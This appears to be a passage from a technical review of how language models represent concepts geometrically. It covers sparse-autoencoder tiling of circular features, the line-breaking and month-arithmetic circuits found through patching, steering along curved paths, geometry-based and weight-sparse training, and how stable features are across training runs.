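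In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams found that features often active together became nearly perpendicular when the encoder had to use the decoder's directions, with unit length and no bias. When they relaxed any of these constraints, many such pairs kept a positive overlap. With a separate encoder, the cross-terms between features, positive and negative together, amounted to 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length. The encoder therefore partly determines whether features that occur together also point in similar directions. An SAE with a constrained encoder might show weaker lobes on the same activations.

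Li and colleagues also applied PCA to the feature directions. The variances of the first 100 components fell roughly as a power of their rank, with an exponent of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. At layer 12, the 100th component thus has about a ninth of the variance of the first, compared with a third at layer 0. The decline was steeper for the features than for the activations. The researchers suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer components, but even at layer 12 the variance falls so gradually that the dictionary is far from lying in a handful of dimensions. PCA on a dictionary also weights rare and common features equally, so the result doesn't give the dimension of what the model usually computes.

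Their measure of clustering is harder to use because they describe it as lower in the middle layers, which by their definition would mean weaker clustering, yet they conclude that features cluster most strongly there.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, asked whether such structure comes from the model or from the SAE. They compared activations with their sparse codes for months, weekdays and chemical elements in three small models. The clusters' average intrinsic dimension was higher for the sparse codes in eight of the nine comparisons, but always by less than 0.5. The researchers had first reduced both sets of points to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which distorts distances, so these small increases are weak evidence that encoding adds dimensions.

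### One circle, many dictionaries

A curved concept shows most clearly how the method can create sparsity. If a concept lies on a circle of radius one, four features pointing to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. The point at 30° has the values 0.87 and 0.50 on the first two. Two features would be enough if their values could be negative, but most SAEs don't allow that. The four directions would work equally well if rotated together by any angle, so the circle has no unique dictionary. This may help explain why separate training runs often learn different features.

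More features lower the cost. The table gives averages over the whole circle.

| Features around the circle | L1 penalty, two neighbours active (no error) | Share of squared length lost, one feature active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

Under either kind of sparsity limit, an SAE does better if it splits the circle into many short arcs, with a feature for each. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on such a circle and found that the features divided it this way. An analyst who saw only the features might report 24 separate sparse concepts, even though they all represent a single angle.

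Tiling could also distort what happens as SAEs grow. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ features reduce the error on a manifold in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, covering common manifolds more finely reduces the loss more than finding rare concepts does. The number of concepts found by an SAE with $N$ features then grows only as

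$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many features finds only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, where only the most common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts. The total error still falls smoothly in this regime, so a good scaling curve doesn't show that the SAE is finding new concepts.

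Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. When the points in their synthetic data also varied in distance from the centre, extra features stopped helping at about two per dimension, probably because a fixed threshold covers a wider arc at larger radii. A feature that responds when the dot product exceeds 0.97 covers 14° on either side of its direction at radius 1, but 61° at radius 2.

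In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, few features pointed in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour, which is also evidence against massive tiling. The researchers estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the features are active, but the frequencies they measured fall with exponents of only −0.57 to −0.74. Under their formula, these exponents would make $\alpha$ negative, which is the harmless case.

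### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues studied what SAEs do with many such shapes at once. They model an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds chosen from a large collection:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

The representation of a text about a cold Tuesday might be the sum of a point on a temperature curve and a point on a weekday circle. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model becomes the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers use the model as a working assumption and don't claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

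An SAE captures a manifold if one small group of features, no more than the number of linear dimensions the manifold occupies, can reconstruct every point on it. The alternative is tiling, which comes in two forms. In shattering, each feature covers its own region and few are active at once. In dilution, several redundant features are active at every point, and the active group shifts gradually along the manifold.

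Bhalla and colleagues prove that accurate reconstruction implies capture when the dictionary contains a suitable group of features and its overlaps satisfy the compressed-sensing recovery condition. The proof assumes an idealised search for the code, but a real encoder computes the code in a single pass.

To test this, they built 48 shapes, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each shape lay in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and every data point was the sum of points on four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on 2 million such sums, with $k$ between 3 and 25. To check whether an SAE had captured a shape, they kept only about as many features as the shape has linear dimensions and measured how well these reconstructed the shape's contribution to the sum.

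Capture was best at around $k = 4$. Unrelated shapes shared features at lower $k$, and features became redundant at higher $k$, so the kind of dictionary depended on the analyst's choice of $k$. The best value is oddly low, because four shapes together occupy about ten linear dimensions on average, and capturing all of them should take about ten active features. The 48 shapes need only about 126 dimensions in total, slightly fewer than the 128 available. This isn't superposition by the researchers' definition, so the benchmark is probably easier than a real model.

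The researchers used five SAE designs to examine concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekdays and years in Llama-3.1-8B. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the manifold's dimension, a pattern they classify as dilution. Some excess is unavoidable, because a non-negative code needs up to two features per dimension. Their greedy selection method may also exaggerate the excess. After it picks the feature for 0° on a circle, it removes that whole line from the residual, so adding the feature for 180° would explain no more variance, even though the code needs both.

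Individual features responded to limited ranges of a concept. For years, some features carried information about the decade and others were active every ten years. The second kind may just respond to the last digit, because Llama 3 splits a year such as 1994 into the tokens "199" and "4", and the researchers read the activation at the last token. For weekdays, different features responded to different days. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekday circle is only seven points with nothing between them, one feature per day is a sensible description and doesn't split up a continuous curve.

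### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE has spread a concept over many features, one could try to find the group afterwards. Similar directions are a poor guide, since features on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which features are active together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let $s_i$ be +1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

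$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, and negative if they exclude each other, after controlling for all the other features. This control removes indirect links, such as a link between two features that occur together only because both accompany a third.

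Couplings within a group should be positive under capture, negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution. The method ignores the sign when it forms groups, so a strong negative coupling links features just as a strong positive one does. It then checks whether each group's codes vary mainly in a few dimensions.

These signs do not always distinguish capture from dilution. The four-feature circle is as compact as a non-negative code can be, but its neighbouring features tend to activate together and its opposite features do not, so by the researchers' criteria it would look more like dilution than capture.

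In the synthetic data, the couplings recovered the true shapes, and the groups were clearest at $k$ between about 8 and 16. In Llama, the researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that two features are active together separated the three concepts best, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. Applied without labels to one SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that seems to track measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. These examples are promising, but they don't show how many concepts the method misses or how many of its groups are spurious. The researchers call such regrouping a workaround.

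They also tested whether the shapes affect the model's output. For weekdays, they averaged the layer-19 activations for each day, reduced the averages to the principal components that hold 90% of the variance, and placed evenly spaced points on straight lines between consecutive averages. They then added each point's offset from the overall mean to the activation of a fixed prompt and recorded the probabilities of the seven day names. As the activation moved from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities changed smoothly.

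This shows that the weekday subspace influences the answer, but it is weak evidence for a continuous circle. A network's output usually changes smoothly along any short line, including one between two isolated points. The test also can't distinguish the curve from a straight line, because with seven equally spaced days, a straight line between neighbouring days stays at least 90% of the radius from the centre.

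### Every design assumes a geometry

An SAE adds directions together, so it suits concepts that combine by addition. Another kind of dictionary stores points and rebuilds an activation as a weighted average of them. Points can trace a single curved shape closely, but they represent combinations of concepts badly. For the seven days of the week and twelve months, a dictionary of directions needs 19 entries if the two concepts add. A dictionary of points needs 84, one for each combination, and none of them represents Tuesday alone. Bhalla and colleagues prove more generally that when a dictionary's points cover a sum of two shapes, they need not lie near either shape.

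The rule for choosing active features also affects how an SAE divides a space. TopK compares features with one another, so it tends to divide the space by angle, while an L1 penalty with fixed thresholds tends to produce flat boundaries. Bhalla and colleagues' plots show this difference in the regions of the weekday features. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) warn in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* that features can reflect the prior an autoencoder imposes rather than the underlying structure.

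They propose features that multiply two readings of the activation:

$$f(x) = (l \cdot x)(r \cdot x).$$

Sums of such products can describe curved shapes. For example, $(d_1 \cdot x)^2 + (d_2 \cdot x)^2$ is constant on a circle in the plane of $d_1$ and $d_2$. Because the formula is explicit, researchers can find the relevant subspace from the weights alone. In work they present as a first step, Dooms and Gauderis found one subspace in which the first digits of years form an off-centre circle, and another in which shades of meaning of "new" form a triangle.

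### Dictionaries of regions and subspaces

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions, each with a centre and ten local directions:

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z_k.$$

They fitted up to 32,000 regions to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region in Llama covers films, and its local directions separate the genres. Another covers the word "National", and its directions separate the contexts where it appears. With more regions, most of Gemma's regions became specific to a word or pattern, while most of Llama's stayed broad. Complex concepts, such as emotions, usually spanned several neighbouring regions.

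The researchers fixed the number of local directions at ten for every region, so ten is not a measurement of the regions' dimension. The method also assigns each activation to one region, or to a weighted average of several, which suits activations that form clusters better than activations that are sums of features. Bhalla and colleagues found that the method explained about 55% of the variance in Llama's activations, compared with around 85% for their SAEs.

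Fel and colleagues keep addition but replace single directions with blocks of $b$ directions. The quantity to minimise has the form

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \times \text{number of active blocks}.$$

Once a block is active, its coordinates can take any values, including negative ones, with no added penalty, so splitting a circle into arcs does not reduce the penalty. Blocks also reduce the number of bits needed to record which parts of the dictionary are active. Choosing 60 of 30,000 single features takes about 620 bits, while choosing 20 of 10,000 blocks of three takes about 205.

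On synthetic sums of manifolds, Fel and colleagues' three versions of the block design recovered individual shapes with an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE and 0.38 for Shafran and colleagues' method. That method's score rose to about 0.88 when Fel and colleagues allowed its regions to be added together. But they generated the data from the block design's own assumption, so the results show that the design works when the assumption is true, not that language models satisfy it.

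Their experiments on real activations all used vision models. In DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest total description. Even when blocks could use 16 dimensions, their average stable rank levelled off near 3. This is better evidence of low dimension than most SAE results, because the blocks could have used more dimensions.

However, stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance of the strongest direction, so it can undercount the dimensions a block uses. In another vision model, InceptionV1, one block represented the orientation of curves through several circular patterns, each occupying two dimensions. The first three patterns held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If the first pattern's variance is split evenly between its two dimensions, the block has a stable rank of about 3.4, even though it uses at least six dimensions.

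## Changing the geometry: interventions and training experiments

A description of an activation may be accurate even if the model doesn't use the structure it describes. Suppose the months form a circle in some layer because neighbouring months appear in similar texts. Later layers could still answer questions about months using another part of the same activation, in which case the model would answer just as well without the circle.

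Researchers intervene on an activation in the middle of a run. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace. Patching replaces that part with the matching part of an activation from a different text. If the subspace is the first two of three coordinates, patching (−2, 4, 9) into (3, 1, 5) gives (−2, 4, 5). Steering moves the activation to a point the researcher chooses, which needn't come from any text.

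The usual control is to apply the same intervention to a random subspace of equal size. This is a weak control because six random directions out of several thousand hold very little of the variation between activations. The result is more convincing if the intervention changes one behaviour in the predicted way and does not affect others.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

The character-counting study by Gurnee and colleagues traces a computation on curves almost from start to finish. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at a fixed width, between 15 and 150 characters. Nothing in the text states the width, but by the third line Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in the right places with high probability.

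In the main example, the line width is 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46. The model handles this in four steps.

1. It counts. Attention heads in the first two layers combine the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Each head in the first layer writes along a nearly straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added together. Five of these heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across the two layers reach 0.97.
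2. It records the width. At each line break, the activation holds the length of the line that has just ended, on a second curve.
3. It compares the two. Attention heads line up the curves so that the match is closest shortly before the line is full.
4. It combines the space left with the length of the word it is about to predict.

The third step depends on how attention works. A head multiplies the current token's activation $x$ by one matrix and an earlier token's activation $y$ by another, and the dot product

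$$(W_Q\,x) \cdot (W_K\,y)$$

determines how much attention the current token pays to the earlier one. Here $x$ contains the count and $y$ the width. Before the multiplication the two curves barely line up, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, a count is almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

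A simplified version shows what the rotation achieves. Put count $i$ at an angle of $2i$ degrees on a circle and width $k$ at $2k$ degrees on another, and let the head turn the count forward by 16 degrees as it brings the circles together. The dot product is then

$$\cos\big(2(i + 8 - k)^\circ\big),$$

which is highest when exactly eight characters remain. For a width of 50, it is 1 at count 42. But the peak is broad, since the score is still 0.72 at count 20. Adding a second circle with 10 degrees per character, and averaging the two scores, lowers the score at count 20 to about −0.02 and leaves it at 1 for count 42. The faster circle repeats every 36 characters, so the score also rises again, to 0.65, at count 6. Gurnee and colleagues see similar faint echoes in the real model, and the softmax in attention largely suppresses them.

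This is also why a single direction would not be enough. If the count and the width were each a position along one direction, the dot product would multiply them, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

One head is still not enough to distinguish every distance, since the first of the three the researchers examined gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The others peak at different distances, and the sum of all three outputs traces a curve that separates every distance. Two dimensions account for 92% of that curve's variance.

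In the last step, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. In two dimensions, with eight characters left, "aluminum" (nine characters with its space) would be at (8, 9) and "tin" at (8, 4), on opposite sides of the diagonal where the two numbers are equal. If both quantities shared one direction, only their sum would be represented, and the model could not distinguish eight characters left and a nine-character word from nine left and an eight-character word. A flat boundary based on the average activations separated real cases that needed a line break from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

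The interventions support this account. Removing the count's subspace from one early layer greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. That selectivity matters more than the researchers' comparison with a random subspace. They also substituted a different count within the six dimensions that hold it, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers, and this moved the line break. The same kind of edit to the two-dimensional curve for remaining space also changed the prediction. Finally, they found character sequences that disrupt the count when they appear in the text, with no direct edit to the activations.

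Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar helix in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three dimensions that contain it sharply increased line-breaking errors at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

### Months, weekdays and ordinary addition

Engels and colleagues, who found the weekday circle in 2024, also altered the circles for days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. This changed the models' answers to arithmetic questions about days and months, and the researchers concluded that the models use the circles for this arithmetic. An obvious way would be to rotate around the circle. With 30 degrees per month, August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60 degrees, which is February.

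A model could also reach February by addition. August is month 8, 8 + 6 = 14, and the fourteenth month is February. Both methods give the same answer, so behaviour alone can't distinguish them. But addition has to represent 14 before converting it, while rotation doesn't record whether the sum was 2 or 14.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does addition. They tested it on questions about months, weekdays and hours, and on plain sums such as "6+8=". When the offset was at most one full cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

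To find where the calculation happens, they trained an optimiser to search for a small subspace that holds one ingredient of the question. If a subspace holds the starting month, patching it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October. The patched activation is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o),$$

where $h_o$ comes from the original question, $h_c$ from the other one, and the columns of $R$ are the directions found by the search. Subspaces of eight dimensions were the best of those tried for months and weekdays. Just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, this worked more than 95% of the time for the starting point and the offset. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the answer became available instead. The same thing happened at the same place in plain addition.

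The circle for the starting month or day was present at that word throughout. At the final token, where the model combines the two inputs, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25.

The most direct evidence comes from patching between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks, and for months their success rate was close to the model's accuracy without patching. When they instead patched month questions into plain sums, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. It never answered with a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching them led to different numbers, as expected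 if the model adds rather than rotates.

This also explains some of the model's mistakes. For example, Llama gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October". When activations from wrongly answered questions like this one were patched into plain sums, the model still produced the right total (here, 20 + 10 = 30) in 63% of cases, so the error often comes from converting the sum to a month.

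Engels and colleagues' result is compatible with this. The circle at the word "August" identifies the month, so changing it changes one of the two numbers the model adds, however it adds them. An intervention can therefore show that the model uses the information a shape carries without showing that the model calculates by moving along the shape.

Circles do take part in the sum, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, rather than 7 for weekdays or 12 for months. Feucht and colleagues found these circles by training probes on plain addition. On the period-10 circle each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding these angles gives 504 degrees, which is 144 after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. The period-20 circle distinguishes 14 from 4 and 24. When the researchers set these circles to a new number, the model's answers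 about months, weekdays and hours also changed, although the probes had never been trained on those tasks. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, so these features may be only part of what the later layers use.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition (2025)* adds two controls for number representations of this kind. The study fitted a helix, which combines circles with a straight axis for size, to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the remaining 20%. These worked better than a fit based on principal components. When the numbers were in random order, the fitted helix had no effect on the output, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit an arbitrary set of activations. The helix did not account for everything the model needs on other numerical tasks.

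Feucht and colleagues also traced the sum to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's feed-forward network. With those 28 set to zero, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%. With all the others set to zero instead, it fell only to 86%. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation, and for cyclic questions about 17 of the 28 take one reading from the starting point and the other from the offset. Products are what one needs to add angles:

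$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b.$$

This is stronger evidence of sparsity than a sparse autoencoder gives. Researchers can rotate the residual stream without changing what the model computes, but they can't do the same to the neurons, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. The count of 28 neurons therefore doesn't depend on a dictionary that an analyst trained to be sparse, though it does depend on the threshold for including a neuron. The study probably misses some neurons that handle large numbers, covers only one model, and doesn't explain how the sum becomes a month.

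### Curved and straight paths

Ordinary steering adds a fixed vector to an activation, which moves it in a straight line. On a circle of days with radius one, the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre. Its direction from the centre is still between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is at a similar distance from all seven days. A path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

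Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths between activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer 28 activations for all questions with the same answer, such as Wednesday, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities. Then they moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

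Probability passed from each day to the next in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, the combined probability of the unrelated tokens sometimes exceeded that of any single day, month, letter or age. Wurgaft and colleagues score a path by adding up how far the outputs stray from the curve of outputs the model produces without intervention. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering (2026)* uses the same score for a method that learns the curve in activation space without labels.

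The contrast between the paths is less surprising given that the curve runs through the averages for the days in between. Any path through those points would probably produce those days in order, including one made of short straight segments, like the one Bhalla and colleagues used for weekdays. So the experiment shows that steering through the middle of the circle works badly, but not that the model needs a curve between neighbouring days.

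Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They specified a natural sequence of outputs and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The resulting path followed the bends of the activation curve. This is better evidence, since they hadn't constrained the optimiser to follow that curve.

They also measured whether distances along the two curves agree.

| Correlation with distance along the output curve | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
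| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Straight-line distance between activations | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

For letters and ages, the near-perfect correlations could arise without any shared shape. A curve drawn in alphabetical order through 26 random points, one per letter and all equally far apart, puts A and E four steps apart. So does a curve through 26 unrelated random points in another space. Distances along the two curves therefore match almost exactly, even though the straight-line distances are all alike and don't correlate. Putting the letters in the same random order on both curves would show how much of the correlation comes from drawing them in a shared order.

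The results fit well with those of Feucht and colleagues. By layer 28, the model has already turned its sum into a day or month, so the curve there represents the answer. A circle at that layer can control the output even though the model did the addition ten layers earlier with different circles.

The advantage of curved paths should also depend on how strongly the activations curve. *Curveball Steering (2026)* confirms this on synthetic surfaces, where its curved method outperformed straight steering by a wider margin as the curvature increased. It measured success by how close the points stayed to the surface and to the target, so this comparison doesn't involve a language model's behaviour.

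### Training a model towards a shape

Researchers can also train a model to have a particular geometry, rather than changing an activation during one run. If performance improves, training towards that geometry is useful, but this doesn't show that ordinary training produces it, because the researchers chose it. For example, if a small model solved more held-out addition problems after training that pulled its representations of numbers towards a helix, the helix would have helped it generalise. But the model might never have formed a helix on its own.

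Todd and colleagues tested whether a shape could replace correct answers as the training signal. They started with Llama-3.1-8B, which already has circles for numbers and a helix for character counts, and trained a small set of added weights to make those shapes more regular. The loss has the form

$$\frac{1}{r_0^2}\,\operatorname*{average}_v \lVert \hat\mu_v - \mu_v \rVert^2 + \lambda \left( \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0} - \tau \right)^2.$$

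The first term pulls the average activation $\hat\mu_v$ for each value $v$ towards its ideal position $\mu_v$, and $r_0$ adjusts for the size of the original shape. The second term controls how widely individual activations scatter around these averages, where $\sigma$ is the scatter, $\sigma_0$ is its value before training, and $\tau$ is the desired ratio. The loss has no term for the model's output.

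For month questions, the target placed the starting month and the offset each on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, using 14 dimensions of layer 18. On the period-5 circle, for example, offsets of 3, 8 and 13 all belong at 216 degrees. Training used questions with sums up to 24, and the test included sums up to 96. For line breaks, the target was a three-dimensional helix in layer 5. Training used widths up to 150 characters, and the test went up to 300.

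| | Original model | Trained on correct answers | Trained on geometry only | Original model with the cleaner shape patched in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month questions answered correctly | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% | 37.3% |
| Average line-break error, in characters | 13.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 12.9 |

Training on geometry worked about as well as training on answers for the month task, and produced roughly two thirds of the improvement for the line-break task. But patching only the cleaner shape into the original model gave almost none of the benefit. For the month task, the researchers recovered most of the benefit by patching the 16 directions in which the original and trained activations differed most. Much of the improvement must therefore lie outside the circles that the loss targeted.

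The line-break results support the same conclusion. An ideal helix explained 93% of the relevant variance after training on geometry, compared with 73% after training on answers and 69% in the original model. The model trained on answers had a less regular helix than the one trained on geometry but made smaller errors, so a more regular helix can't be the main reason it improved.

Todd and colleagues regard their results as validating the earlier accounts of these shapes. The results show that the accounts identify a good place and a good target for training. However, the targets also encode the month and offset in each question, which together determine the answer. Training towards an arbitrary point for each month and each offset would show how much of the gain comes from the circles and how much from clear labels for the inputs.

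Numbers, dates and positions have an obvious shape to aim for, but kitchen objects and the analogy between argument and war don't, so these experiments provide little evidence about the parts of the ambitious claim that concern objects and analogies. *GeoLAN (2026)* applies geometry-aware training more generally, to Gemma-3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and to Llama-3-8B. It often kept task accuracy while improving geometric measures, with the clearest benefits in mid-sized models. Training for a geometric property will usually improve measures of it, so the accuracy result is more informative. It shows that models can often have such a geometry without losing accuracy, but not that the original models had it.

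### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can impose sparsity on the weights instead of the activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also made the activations mildly sparse, leaving about one in four nonzero at the points where they applied the limit.

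Constraining most weights to be zero gives individual coordinates a meaning they lack in an ordinary residual stream. Rotating the stream would mix the coordinates and make zero weights nonzero, so the constraint rules out nearly all rotations. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them. Sparser weights also made the residual stream sparser, although the researchers did not constrain it directly.

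To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still perform it when everything else was frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with equal overall prediction quality. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

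Part of the 16-fold reduction may come from how the researchers count connections. Their method removes whole components and then counts the non-zero weights between those that remain. If ten components in one layer feed ten in the next, a dense matrix adds 100 connections to the count, even if ten would be enough. The circuits the researchers traced by hand are therefore important additional evidence.

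The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

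Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when this average is above 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two brackets. If the list is twice as long but still has two open brackets, the average drops to 0.1 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and found it in the full sparse model. It also occurred in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

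For a given total size, models with sparser weights make worse predictions. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of equal ability. The researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and in harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several components.

They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training maps between their activations. In the sparse model, they changed a coordinate that represents the type of quotation mark, then mapped the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit for a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. Both examples were hand-picked, but they show how sparse training might eventually help us understand ordinary models.

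Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single non-zero weights make sense across all kinds of text, without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if it covered at most half of all positions, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

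About 15% of the sampled weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. Those two models differ in many ways, so a better comparison is between two models that Drori trained with the same architecture on the same simple stories: 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but most non-zero weights still have no short rule that passes.

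Removing weights after training doesn't have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler (2026)* pruned vision transformers to 70% and 90% zeros. The circuits for recognising particular classes then contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, roughly what one would expect if pruning thinned the whole network evenly. Their share of the surviving weights did not shrink, and in some cases they involved more components. The smaller circuits in Gao and colleagues' models therefore probably depend on training under the constraint, so they are poor evidence that ordinary models contain equally small circuits.

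## Whether the structure stays the same across runs, contexts and models

Researchers usually find a circle, an analogy or a set of features by analysing one model once. A second analysis, a reworded prompt or another model may give a different result. Whether that counts against a stable geometry depends on whether the geometry is claimed to be stable across analyses, prompts or models.

### What stays the same, and what varies

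| What stays the same | Differences it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Each single feature | A different order of the features |
| A subspace | Different directions for the features inside it |
| All distances between concepts | A rotation, reflection or shift of the whole space |
| The rank order of those distances | Stretching, as long as no distance overtakes another |
| Each concept's nearest neighbours | Any rearrangement of concepts further away |

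Researchers who claim that a structure is stable also need to say what they varied. This could be the random starting point of the analysis, the data analysed, the wording of the prompt, the conversation so far, the layer, the model's training run or the model family. The repeated fits to GPT-3.5's odd-one-out choices, for example, varied only the random starting point.

The two columns matter because the distances between concepts can stay the same while the axes change. Suppose an analysis returns two coordinates, one for being an animal and one for size, with mouse at (2, 0), elephant at (2, 2) and lorry at (0, 2). A second analysis rotates these points by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 1.41), (0, 2.83) and (−1.41, 1.41) in the same order. The distances are unchanged: 2 from mouse to elephant, 2 from elephant to lorry and 2.83 from mouse to lorry. But the first coordinate no longer groups the animals,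 since mouse and elephant now differ on it as much as elephant and lorry do.

### Dictionaries from different starting points

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether features stay the same across training runs. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights.

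The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the features of two runs must be paired before they can be compared. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. It was run once on the encoder's vectors and once on the decoder's. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on a feed-forward network in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features each, shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia network, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. The threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.7, isn't especially strict. Two directions that meet it can be 46 degrees apart, although unrelated directions in a large space have cosines near zero.

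Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. They compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. Removing the features that kept recurring damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features.

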